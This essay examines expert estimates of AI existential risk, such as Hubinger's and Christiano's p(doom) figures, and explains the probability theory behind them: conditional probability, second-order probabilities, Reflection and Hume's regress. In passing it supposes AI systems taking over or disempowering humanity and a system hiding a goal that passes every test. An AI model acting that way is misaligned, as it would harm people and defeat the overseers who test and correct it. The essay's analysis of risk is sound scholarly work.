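# Expert estimates of AI existential risk: calibration and probabilities of probabilities

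## What an expert's probability of AI catastrophe says

An estimate of AI existential risk is the probability that a person or group assigns to artificial intelligence causing an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including a future in which people survive but never regain control of their own affairs. People in the AI industry call this probability "p(doom)", and their estimates differ widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It gives no figure from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, only his remark that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Many people who state a figure also warn against trusting it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, told CNN in August 2026 that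 the probability was between 10% and 20%, and that anyone who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

These figures became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems act on human goals and values), replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries that later systems will improve themselves into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly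 everything. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Critics answered within days. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026), an engineer who builds computers, stressed that the claim is about the death of every human, when even a claim of billions of deaths would be extraordinary. He demanded evidence to match. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to the number itself. Gold argued that people who hear "10%" from the head of a safety team take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists, by comparison, had earlier outbreaks to study when COVID arrived. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim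 Harford (2026) wondered what a sensible estimate would look like.

### Credence and chance

Gold writes that figures like Hubinger's are "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment". That seems right, and Hubinger's "I personally think" suggests he would agree.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A chance is a feature of the world, such as the bias of a coin. The two can differ. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone who draws a coin without knowing which kind it is should have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads, although no coin in the bag has a 0.5 chance of heads.

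Human extinction has no record of frequencies like those behind the percentages in insurance tables, although readers naturally interpret Hubinger's percentage the same way. It isn't obvious that extinction has a definite chance at all, but a credence in it still has meaning. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction by some date thinks it exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. Philosophers often explain credences through bets, and a bet on extinction can work if the pessimist receives the money first, since nobody could collect afterwards. Ignoring interest, a pessimist with a credence of 0.1 should accept $100 today in return for a promise to repay $111 if humanity is still around at the deadline, because her expected repayment is 0.9 × $111, or just under $100.

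So Shendruk goes too far in calling such a prediction meaningless. A better objection is that a credence can be meaningful but badly inaccurate, since the definition of credence doesn't require accuracy.

A number is also more informative than a phrase. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader could take that to mean 1% and another 40%. In November, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him how likely AIs were to take over or disempower humanity. He answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". This is still imprecise, but it rules out many of the probabilities that "meaningful" could cover.

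### Conditions and odds

Christiano attached conditions to his answer, and following them takes a little probability theory.

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A assuming B is true. It equals the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of B. If someone thinks there is a 0.5 probability that developers will build superintelligence by 2040, and a 0.1 probability that they will build it by then and it will kill everyone, her conditional probability of extinction given superintelligence by 2040 is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

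By the law of total probability, an event's overall probability is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. If the risk is 0.2 when developers build superintelligence and 0.01 when they don't, and each case has a probability of 0.5, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.105.

Much of the public argument mixes these two kinds of figure. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Its central claim is conditional: if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The overall risk also depends on how likely researchers are to build it. One person might give superintelligence this decade a 12% chance and extinction given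 superintelligence 90%, while another gives them 90% and 12%. Leaving aside extinction by weaker AI, both arrive at an overall risk of 10.8% and could sign Hubinger's sentence, but they'd disagree about almost everything else, including what to do.

Christiano explained the conditions behind his estimate more fully than most. If developers move at full speed, without precautions that would significantly slow them, he puts the risk of takeover within a year at "significantly more than" 10%. He also gives about a one-in-three probability of superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down. His overall 10% is then a weighted average of a fast case and a slow one. For example, a 20% risk in the fast case and a 2% risk in the slow case would give 10% overall if the fast case had a probability of about 44%.

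His two statements about the fast case also constrain each other. If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, the risk at full speed is one third multiplied by the probability of takeover given superintelligence. That risk cannot exceed one third, and it exceeds 10% only if the probability of takeover given superintelligence exceeds 30%. Someone who finds Christiano's figure absurd can therefore say whether they reject the one third or the 30%. Hubinger gives only ">10%", with no component probabilities for a critic to dispute.

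The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1/9. Odds make the effect of evidence easy to compute. If a piece of evidence is four times as likely to appear when catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, it multiplies the odds by four, from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a probability of 31%. Odds also make differences between probabilities near 0% or 100% easier to see. The step from 99% to Yampolskiy's 99.99% is less than one percentage point, but it multiplies the odds about a hundredfold, from 99 to 9,999. On a scale of log odds, the logarithm of the odds, multiplying the odds by a given factor is always a step of the same length.

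### Which event, and by when

Hubinger's sentence specified an event (all humans die, and AI kills them), a deadline (September 2036) and a lower bound (10%), with no condition. Within a week, coverage had altered or obscured each of these. Maxwell's opening paragraph gives a flat 10% and adds "without proper safeguards". If safeguards help at all, the risk without them is higher than the overall risk, so a reader who takes the 10% as conditional will infer too low an overall figure. Shendruk moved the deadline to 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over the decade would mean only a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Cantrill also attributed the 10% to Coxon, whose post, as Maxwell quotes it, has the nearer deadline and no number. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, is accurate but can be read as saying that AI has a 10%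 chance of becoming *able* to kill everyone, a much weaker claim than that it will.

The estimates below differ in the same ways. Two come from groups. The specialists in existential risk took part in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The AI forecasters are systems that predict AI disasters for a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

| Who, and when | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Source |
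|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | Maxwell; CBS News |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | "more like" 10% than 1% | AIs take over or disempower humanity | within one year | Patel |
| Geoffrey Hinton, August 2026 | 10–20%, though "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (to the BBC) | "p(doom)", not defined | none | Scribner; Harford |
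| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, undated | 10–25% | a "catastrophic outcome" | none | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, undated | no figure; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "p(doom)", not defined | none | Scribner |
| Existential-risk specialists, late 2022 | median 4.75% | AI causes human extinction | by 2100 | Shendruk |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | under 0.5%; under 5% | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | by 2030; by 2050 | Harford |

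Hubinger and Christiano both give figures of roughly 10%, but for different events and with deadlines nine years apart. At a constant yearly risk, Hubinger's minimum is about 1% a year, while Christiano's 10% a year would compound to 65% over ten years. Neither has to accept this conversion, since both expect the danger to arrive with superintelligence rather than evenly from year to year, but it shows how little readers can learn from the shared 10% alone. Christiano's figure is for takeover, which might leave most people alive, so deriving a probability of extinction from it also requires the probability of extinction given takeover.

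The word "catastrophe" varies the most in meaning. Scribner reproduces results from a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which experts estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. They gave 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for harm from false information. For false information, most of them presumably had in mind harm short of human extinction. In the forecasting surveys discussed in later sections, "AI catastrophe" has the narrower meaning of an event caused by AI in which at least 10% of people die within a few years.

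Answers to different questions can still be compared when one event includes another. If AI kills everyone, it has also killed a tenth of humanity, so the probability of extinction from AI by a given date can't be higher than the probability of an AI catastrophe by that date. A later deadline can't lower a probability either. Permanent disempowerment doesn't fit this ordering, because it could happen with few deaths, and a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without preventing the survivors from recovering.

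These inequalities show that some of the disagreement in the table is real, not just a result of different wording. The AI forecasters give less than a 5% chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity by 2050, so they must also give less than 5% to AI killing everyone by 2036. Hubinger gives that more than 10%. The specialists' median of 4.75% for extinction by 2100 also conflicts with his figure, though they answered in 2022 and may think differently now.

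Christiano and the AI forecasters, on the other hand, do not strictly contradict each other. Someone could accept both his 10% for a takeover within the year and the forecasters' 0.5% for mass death by 2030 if she held the strange but coherent belief that fewer than one takeover in twenty would kill a tenth of humanity by then.

Estimates vary widely even when everyone answers the same question. Participants in the 2022 tournament all estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, and Shendruk reports that in nearly every group the answers ranged from 0% to about 75%.

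### Being unsure of the number

People who add "but I'm not sure of my number" may have quite different doubts, and what they should do about a doubt depends on which kind it is.

Some experts take into account the people who disagree with them when they give a probability. Bensinger and colleagues quote two statements by Hinton that seem to conflict. He said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he said, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". The second statement gives no time frame, which may explain part of the gap. An expert may also have one figure based on her own reading of the arguments and another, for public use, that allows for able colleagues who read them differently. She can treat their disagreement as evidence about how AI systems will behave only if she takes a view on whose judgement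 is reliable, including her own.

A person can also have reason to doubt the argument behind her figure, even if nobody has ever disagreed with her. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes this state in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He pictures the debate as layers, with the obvious arguments at the bottom, the standard rejoinders above them, and then the rejoinders to those. He writes that until recently his own reasons for not worrying came from the bottom layer. He now calls himself "far too uncertain" to press any position. Someone in that situation suspects that the next rejoinder could refute the reasoning behind her estimate, and she can't use that reasoning to work out what her estimate should be if that happens.

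Others mean something more like a measurement error. "I'm 70% sure that the risk is above 5%" is a second-order probability, which is the probability that a statement about another probability is true. The speaker treats the risk as a quantity with a definite but unknown value and distributes her belief over its possible values, as she could with the bias of a coin from the bag. The spread is how widely she distributes it. Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 10–25% may be reports of this kind, or they may just be rounding. The unknown quantity for the coin is its chance of landing heads, but it is much less clear what the 70% is about when the risk is extinction.

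## What a probability of a probability means

Someone who is 70% sure that the risk of extinction from AI is above 5% is talking about two probabilities. The 70% is her own credence. The risk can't also be her present credence, unless she is only guessing at what she herself thinks. The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrated this difficulty in his 1987 paper *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* by comparing a credence to the reading on a mental thermometer that measures how certain a person is of a claim. It is unclear how the thermometer could take its own readings as input, or what a second thermometer would measure. The risk makes more sense as a feature of the world, or as the credence of someone better informed, who could be the speaker herself at a later date.

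When people talk about "the risk" of extinction from AI as if it were like a coin's bias, they presumably mean a chance that ignores most of the detail, as the chance of heads ignores the force and angle of the toss. If the present state of the world already determines whether AI will kill everyone, a chance that took every detail into account would be 0 or 1. Anyone 70% sure that this chance exceeds 5% would then be 70% sure of extinction, which hardly anybody means. Pearl points out that a model of a coin that included all of Newtonian mechanics and molecular physics would leave almost no room for probabilities. People agree on what to ignore about a coin because nobody in an ordinary game can measure the toss. For AI, it's unclear whether "the risk" should take next year's laws as given or average over the laws that governments might pass.

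Some theorists reject objective chances. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held that no objective interpretation of probability makes sense, according to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*. The physicist E. T. Jaynes described a "mind-projection fallacy", in which people mistake a description of their own information for a property of the outside world. *"Higher-order" probabilities* (2001), a mailing-list exchange, applies Jaynes's phrase to talk of "true" probabilities.

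A sceptic about chance can still interpret the 70% by imagining an ideal adviser who never reasons badly and may have more evidence than the speaker. The speaker has to decide how much this adviser knows. An adviser who can see the future doesn't help, because her credence is again 0 or 1. If the adviser has only the speaker's evidence, the spread of the speaker's probabilities for her credence measures the speaker's doubts about their own reasoning. The spread should usually be wider if the adviser has also read every unpublished safety test at the AI companies.

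The speaker's own credence in, say, 2030 is a more modest candidate, and the only one that anybody will be able to look up.

### Miller's principle and the averaging rule

In each case the speaker would normally defer to the inner probability if she learned it. If she learned that the ideal adviser put extinction at 30%, she would put it at 30% too. Philosophers call this Miller's principle:

P(A | the better-informed probability of A is x) = x

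The principle assumes that the speaker has no relevant information that the better-informed source lacks. Someone who has already seen the coin land should ignore its bias. Some exceptions are less obvious, and *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) discusses several that affect even ordinary inferences from a chance to a credence.

The x must also be a particular number. David Miller, after whom the principle is named, published it in 1966 as part of a paradox. In the paradox, x stands for "the chance of tails". If the chance of heads equals the chance of tails, both are 0.5, so one's credence in heads should be 0.5. But the principle seems to require that this credence also equal the chance of tails, whatever that is. The chance of tails would then have to be 0.5 for every coin. The usual reply is that x can be a number such as 0.3 or 0.9, but not a description whose value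 the speaker doesn't know.

The logician Haim Gaifman turned the idea into a full mathematical theory in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1986, reprinted in 2016). He treats "the expert's probability of rain is between 0.7 and 0.9" as an event, so a person can assign it a probability just as she can assign one to rain. His central axiom is Miller's principle for ranges: given that the expert's probability of rain lies in a range, the person's own probability of rain lies in it too.

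A rule about averages follows in two steps. Suppose the inner probability could be x₁, x₂ or some other value, and the speaker gives these values the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. By the law of total probability, her credence in A is the average of her conditional credences, one for each value, weighted by the q's. By Miller's principle, her credence in A given that the inner probability is x₁ is just x₁, and likewise for the others. So

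P(A) = q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + …

Her credence today is therefore the expected value of the inner probability, meaning its average weighted by how likely she thinks each value is.

Gaifman's example is a cartoon in which a weather forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 70% chance that, later in the evening, the chance of rain will be 80%. The forecaster can coherently believe both only if 60% is the average of the possible evening forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. The 80% forecast contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to that average. The remaining 0.04 must come from the other 30% of cases, so the forecasts in those cases must average 0.04 / 0.3, or about 13%. If the forecaster had announced a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, the two statements would be incoherent, because the 80% forecast alone contributes more than 0.5.

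The same arithmetic applies to AI. Someone who gives a 50% probability to a risk of 2% and a 50% probability to a risk of 30% has a credence in catastrophe of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16, or 16%. She needn't think 16% is a possible value of the risk, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5 even though no single roll can be 3.5.

People often multiply the numbers in "a 10% chance of a 10% chance" and get 1%, when they should average the risk across all cases, weighted by how likely each case is. The total is 1% only if the risk is zero in the other 90% of cases. If the risk in those cases is 5%, the total is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 5.5%. If it is 20%, the total is 19%.

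Someone who says "I'm 70% sure that the risk is above 5%" could have an overall credence anywhere from about 3.5% to 71.5%. The average is about 3.5% if the risk is barely above 5% in the 70% of cases and zero in the rest. It is 71.5% if the risk is 100% in the 70% of cases and 5% in the rest. Two people could therefore both say the sentence sincerely even if one thinks extinction very unlikely and the other expects it.

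### Expecting to change one's mind

When the inner probability is one's own later credence, the averaging rule requires today's credence to equal the average of the credences one might have later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this requirement Reflection. If it holds, nobody can coherently expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. Someone who expects her estimate next year to average 16% should have an estimate of 16% now.

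An expert can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of mind, even if the average change she expects is zero. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, her probability of doom will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Her probability now is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. She is 80% confident that it will rise, but a rise would be 8 points and a fall would be 32, so the average change is zero.

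Carlsmith worries about a person who gives a 20% chance of doom when she imagines a scary-smart GPT-6 from a distance, but would say 50% in front of the real thing. She will accept bad bets. For example, consider a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom (ignoring the problem of collecting after doom). Today she would agree to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, since she expects it to be worth only $20 to her then. But if that happens, she will value the ticket at $50 and buy it back at that price, losing $20. A bookmaker can make a loss certain by adding a side bet that pays her $4 if GPT-6 is scary smart and costs her $16 if it isn't, which is fair given her 80% probability that it will be. She then loses $16 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

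The averaging rule also limits how likely someone can expect large changes to be. Suppose her credence is p and she thinks there is a probability q that it will later be at least k times as high. Her credence in the remaining cases can't be below zero, so her average later credence is at least q × k × p. This average has to equal p, so q can be at most 1/k. She should give at most a 50% probability to her estimate ever doubling and at most 10% to it growing tenfold. An existential-risk specialist at 4.75%, the median in the 2022 tournament, should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 47.5%. The same limit applies to the probability of survival. Someone who shares Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate gives survival a probability of 0.01%. Dropping to 99% would multiply that by a hundred, so she should give at most a 1% probability to her estimate ever falling that far.

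Carlsmith applied the test to himself. In 2021 he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that developers would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. If doom requires such systems, the two figures imply a risk of only about 8% once they exist, and he realised that he expected to be more worried than that when he faced them. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely in 2021. He allows that new evidence may explain the change, but thinks he may also just have been wrong, in which case he recommends saying "oops" and moving on. That seems sensible, since defending a bad old estimate to stay consistent would make the new one worse.

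Carlsmith also reports that his worry about AI varies from day to day, as do other people's. A reader of his essay used the averaging rule to calculate how unlikely repeated swings should be. Someone whose estimate is 20% can be at most two-thirds sure that it will reach 30%, and someone at 30% can be at most seven-eighths sure that it will fall back to 20%. The probability of ten such round trips is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about half a percent. A person who regularly alternates between two estimates is probably reacting to whichever arguments are on her mind that day, and her average estimate is likely to be a better guide than either.

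A steady rise over several years is less suspicious. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* responds to people who see an acquaintance slowly grow more worried about AI and complain that she should move straight to where the trend is heading. Carlsmith gives an example of a reasonable, predictable rise, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river, and there is an 80% probability of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers' probability of dying is 8%. They are 80% sure that the sign won't appear and that this probability will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably survivable is in a similar position, and should expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches.

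Sometimes people can be certain that their credence will move in a particular direction, if the time of the change isn't fixed in advance. Pruss (2023) recounts a puzzle by the philosopher Alan Hájek about a cable installer who will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., with even odds on morning and afternoon. There is bound to be a moment after 8 when the installer hasn't come yet, and by then the customer's credence in the afternoon has risen above 0.5. But at any fixed time, the average of the customer's possible credences, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.5. If every arrival time is equally likely, then at 10 a.m. there is a 25% probability that the installer has already come and the credence is 0, and a 75% probability that the customer is still waiting and the credence is 2/3.

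Extinction has the same structure. Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years and spreads the risk evenly over that period. If humanity survives the first five years, her estimate of the chance of extinction by the original deadline will have fallen to about 5%. Every survivor will see this fall, because nobody is left to record the cases in which the probability went to 1. The fall is therefore not evidence that her first estimate was too high.

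Taken literally, Reflection has clear counterexamples, and Michael Rescorla reports in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that most philosophers find it implausible. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample. In one, a person knows that she is about to take a drug that will make her 99% sure she can fly by flapping her arms, but this gives her no reason to believe it now. In another, she is eating spaghetti and knows that she will later forget this and remember only that she has spaghetti for one dinner in ten. She shouldn't lower her credence that she is having spaghetti to 10% while she is eating it. In Briggs's own example, an agnostic may enrol at a university where the professors think people can choose their beliefs, and expects to become a theist there.

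A graduate who expects to become more worried about AI after joining a safety team should raise her estimate of the risk now only as far as she thinks her colleagues will show her good evidence, and should discount any effect of wanting to fit in. Briggs defends a qualified version of Reflection that fits this case. It applies to a person who is certain that her later self will learn only true things and update on them correctly. Someone who is nearly certain of this should come close to obeying it.

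### Whether anyone needs second-order probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory treats credences as guides to action, saw the appeal of probabilities of probabilities but rejected them. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) describes someone who thinks that all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also that four or five heads are more likely than heads on both of the first two tosses. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the first implies a probability of 6/32 for four or five heads and 8/32 for heads on both of the first two tosses. Almost everyone would drop the second belief, because they feel surer of the first. Savage admitted that his theory gave no precise account of this feeling.

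Second-order probabilities look like the natural way to describe it. Savage credits Max Woodbury with the objection that a person who has them can always average them, and the average then does the job of the single number that they were supposed to replace. An expert who feels uneasy about her 16% might say instead that the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, but a bet on catastrophe should have the same price for her as before. Savage added that second-order probabilities seem to require third-order ones, and so on without end. (David Hume had built a sceptical argument on a similar regress.)

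Woodbury's objection seems right about a single bet on a single event. But the average can leave out some of what the expert knows. Many different spreads have the same average, and she will need more than the average to work out how new evidence should change it.

De Finetti proved a result about someone who thinks that the order of heads and tails in a long series of tosses carries no information, so that only the number of heads matters. Her credences about the tosses behave exactly as if the coin had an unknown bias and she had spread her belief over its possible values. She doesn't have to believe that the bias exists, because a statement about it is shorthand for what she expects from many tosses and how she would learn from them. Savage considered this a satisfactory analysis of the unknown coin. It's much less help with human extinction, which can happen only once. Someone who says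 that the risk is "2% or 30%" can't translate the statement into expectations about a series of extinctions, and has to explain it some other way.

*Higher Order Probabilities*, by the philosopher Henry Kyburg (1987), shows that the mathematics needs no separate second level in either case. It combines the two levels into one joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of an inner probability and an outcome. The expert with equal credences in 2% and 30% would assign 1% to low risk and catastrophe, 49% to low risk and no catastrophe, 15% to high risk and catastrophe, and 35% to high risk and no catastrophe. The two catastrophe entries add up to 16%. She can also calculate from this distribution that, if a catastrophe happened, the probability that the high risk had been the right one would be 15/16.

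Kyburg thought a probability of a probability could be averaged into a single probability even when the inner one was a physical chance and the outer one a degree of belief. He considered a bet that the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die will be a two. Only that roll decides who gets paid, so the die's long-run frequency of twos matters only as a guide to it. Anyone whose credence in a two differed from the average chance of a two over the possible loadings would, he said, be "rationally obligated to bet against himself". He concluded that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually, though they may sometimes make a calculation easier. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) restates the point in modern terms. Higher-order probabilities exist, but a person can derive all of them from her original model.

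Brian Skyrms defended probabilities of probabilities. According to Kyburg, Skyrms argued that they describe real psychological states and help explain how beliefs change. Someone may be almost certain that the probability of heads is a half, but no more than 50% confident in her estimate that a woman in a blue suit has a 0.8 probability of choosing a blue tie. The difference in confidence shows how ready she is to revise each estimate.

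Skyrms also used second-order probabilities to derive Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on evidence that changes a claim's probability without making the claim certain. In the earlier example, the risk of extinction was 0.2 if developers build superintelligence by 2040 and 0.01 if they don't, so a 0.5 probability of superintelligence gave an overall risk of 10.5%. If news of faster progress raises that 0.5 to 0.8, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 16.2%. The calculation keeps the 0.2 and the 0.01 fixed, and Kyburg objects that this is inappropriate when those conditional probabilities are under investigation. Conditional probabilities about AI risk usually are under investigation. Faster progress might also leave less time for safety research, so the same news could raise the 0.2.

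Kyburg's result settles the mathematical question, but not the question of what the speaker means by "2%" and "30%". Pearl has the best answer to the second question for an event like extinction.

### Probabilities that could move

Following de Finetti, Pearl describes a person as unsure of a probability if they know of fairly likely contingencies that would change it substantially. Contingencies are his term for facts the person could learn.

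Pearl compares an ordinary coin with one that a crooked gambler made in a basement. The probability of heads is 50% for both. For the gambler's coin, Pearl supposes an 80% probability that it is fair, a 10% probability that its chance of heads is 0.6, and a 10% probability that its chance of heads is 0.4. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5. The variance, which is the average squared distance from 0.5, is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 4.5 percentage points. The ordinary coin could be loaded too, but that is so unlikely that its standard deviation is close to zero. Calculating the spread requires only a model of how the coin might have come to be loaded, with no second-order probabilities.

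New evidence can change the spread without changing the average, and it doesn't always make a person surer of her number. If the gambler confesses to loading the coin but won't say which way, the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The overall probability of heads is still 50%, but the standard deviation has risen to 10 points.

On Pearl's account, "I'm 70% sure that the risk is above 5%" means that the speaker can list some unsettled questions about AI, and that she gives a total probability of 70% to the answers that would put her estimate of the risk above 5%. This account doesn't require an objective chance of extinction or an ideal adviser.

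She also doesn't have to expect an answer in time. Pearl imagines a doctor who gives a patient a 10% probability of stomach cancer, based only on how common it is at the clinic. The patient refuses to answer any questions, so the doctor knows her estimate won't change, but this makes her no surer of it. Some AI pessimists think that everything will look fine until a sudden end. If they are right, their later credences may hardly differ from their present ones, however many contingencies they can list. The spread of an expert's possible later credences can therefore be much narrower than her spread over contingencies, and it matters which she is reporting.

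### Choosing the contingencies

Pearl reports that de Finetti saw a problem with this account, which is that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread without changing the overall probability. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if an ordinary coin lands heads. If the bell counts as a contingency, the probability of heads becomes 0 or 1 depending on whether it rings. On this account, confidence in the 50% then disappears, even though learning that the bell exists would make nobody less sure of it.

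The warning applies with full force to AI. Take an expert with a credence of 16% in an AI catastrophe, and give her three different contingencies:

| Contingency | Her credence in each case | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| which of two equally likely candidates wins an election | 15% or 17% | 16% | 1 point |
| whether today's alignment methods will work on superintelligence (50% likely) | 2% or 30% | 16% | 14 points |
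| whether an alarm sounds that goes off if and only if a catastrophe happens (16% likely) | 100% or 0% | 16% | 37 points |

She could honestly describe her estimate as "between 15% and 17%", "between 2% and 30%" or "between 0% and 100%" without changing her mind about anything.

Pearl's remedy is to exclude consequences of the event and count only its direct causes in the person's model, along with the direct causes of whatever she has already observed. This excludes both the alarm and the bell. The election and the alignment methods remain, since both could plausibly affect the outcome. She could include both and then add more detailed causes, such as whether a particular training run gives a system a hidden goal and whether engineers notice it. With enough detail, the outcome would be practically settled in every case, and her credences would again be near 0 or 100%.

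Pearl stops this for coins by leaving out facts that nobody could normally discover. Whether a gambler loaded the coin counts, because the gambler might confess, but the motion of each toss doesn't, because nobody measures it. Experts on AI disagree about what anyone could discover in advance. Someone who thinks that tests will reveal a hidden goal has a reason to count it as a contingency, while someone who thinks that a capable system would pass every test might leave it out, like the motion of the coin. The two could both give 16% and have the same fears, and still report very different spreads. Pearl concedes that people's sense of confidence varies with the assumptions they happen to spell out.

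A range of probabilities is informative only if the expert names the conditions it depends on. Paul Christiano named one when he distinguished a future in which developers go at full speed from one in which they slow down, and anyone can observe which one happens. The coverage of Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% and Dario Amodei's 10–25% gave no such conditions, so readers can't tell what news would move either man to the top of his range.

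## Doubting one's own estimate

Suppose an expert has an argument that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, but she is only 60% sure that the argument is sound. It is tempting to multiply the two numbers and report 12%, but, as with "a 10% chance of a 10% chance", the product leaves out the risk in the other cases. Her credence should be

P(catastrophe) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × r

where r is the probability of catastrophe if her argument is unsound. This comes to 12% if r is zero, 14% if r is 5% and 32% if r is 50%.

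The mistake is easier to see if she also applies the 60% to the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. Her argument puts that probability at 80%, and 60% of 80% is 48%. If she reported both products, she would be assigning 12% to catastrophe and 48% to no catastrophe, leaving 40% unaccounted for.

Sometimes r is close to zero. If the only reason to think a bridge will fall is one engineer's calculation, and that calculation contains a mistake, the bridge is probably as safe as any other. Arguments about AI are rarely like this, because an argument that puts the risk at 20% usually includes reasons for optimism as well as for worry, such as an assumption that developers would notice a dangerous system in time. If the mistake is in that assumption, the risk is higher than 20%.

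To estimate r, the expert has to imagine learning that her argument is unsound without learning why. She would then have to rely on whatever else she knows, including other arguments and the opinions of people who never accepted her argument. r is hard to estimate, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero.

### Hume's regress

Her 60% is also a guess, so she may wonder whether to discount her estimate again. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that a person who kept following such doubts would end up believing nothing.

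Hume starts with mathematics. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so a mathematician's confidence in a new proof should depend on how often such reasoning has gone wrong before. The same holds for judgements that were only probable to begin with. A careful person has to allow for the weakness of her own judgement as well as the uncertainty in the subject. But her assessment of that weakness is also fallible, so she has to allow for error in it too. Even if this further check comes out in her favour, Hume says, it rests only on probability and so "must weaken still further our first evidence". A fourth doubt then applies to the third, and so on forever. Hume concludes that, since nothing finite can survive infinitely many reductions, the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

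Hume didn't think anyone could actually reason like this. He believed his argument contained no error, yet he saw that people who followed it went on believing things as before. He explained this by saying that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning. After the first doubt or two, the mind has to strain to follow the argument, and further doubts have less effect on belief.

Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, suggests that Hume was using a scale on which 1 is certain truth, −1 is certain falsehood and 0 is indifference. "Extinction of belief" would then be 0 on that scale, which is a probability of 50%. A probability of zero would mean certainty that the claim is false, not scepticism about it. A 20% estimate of AI catastrophe is −0.6 on Hume's scale, so someone who applied the regress to it would end up more worried, at 50%.

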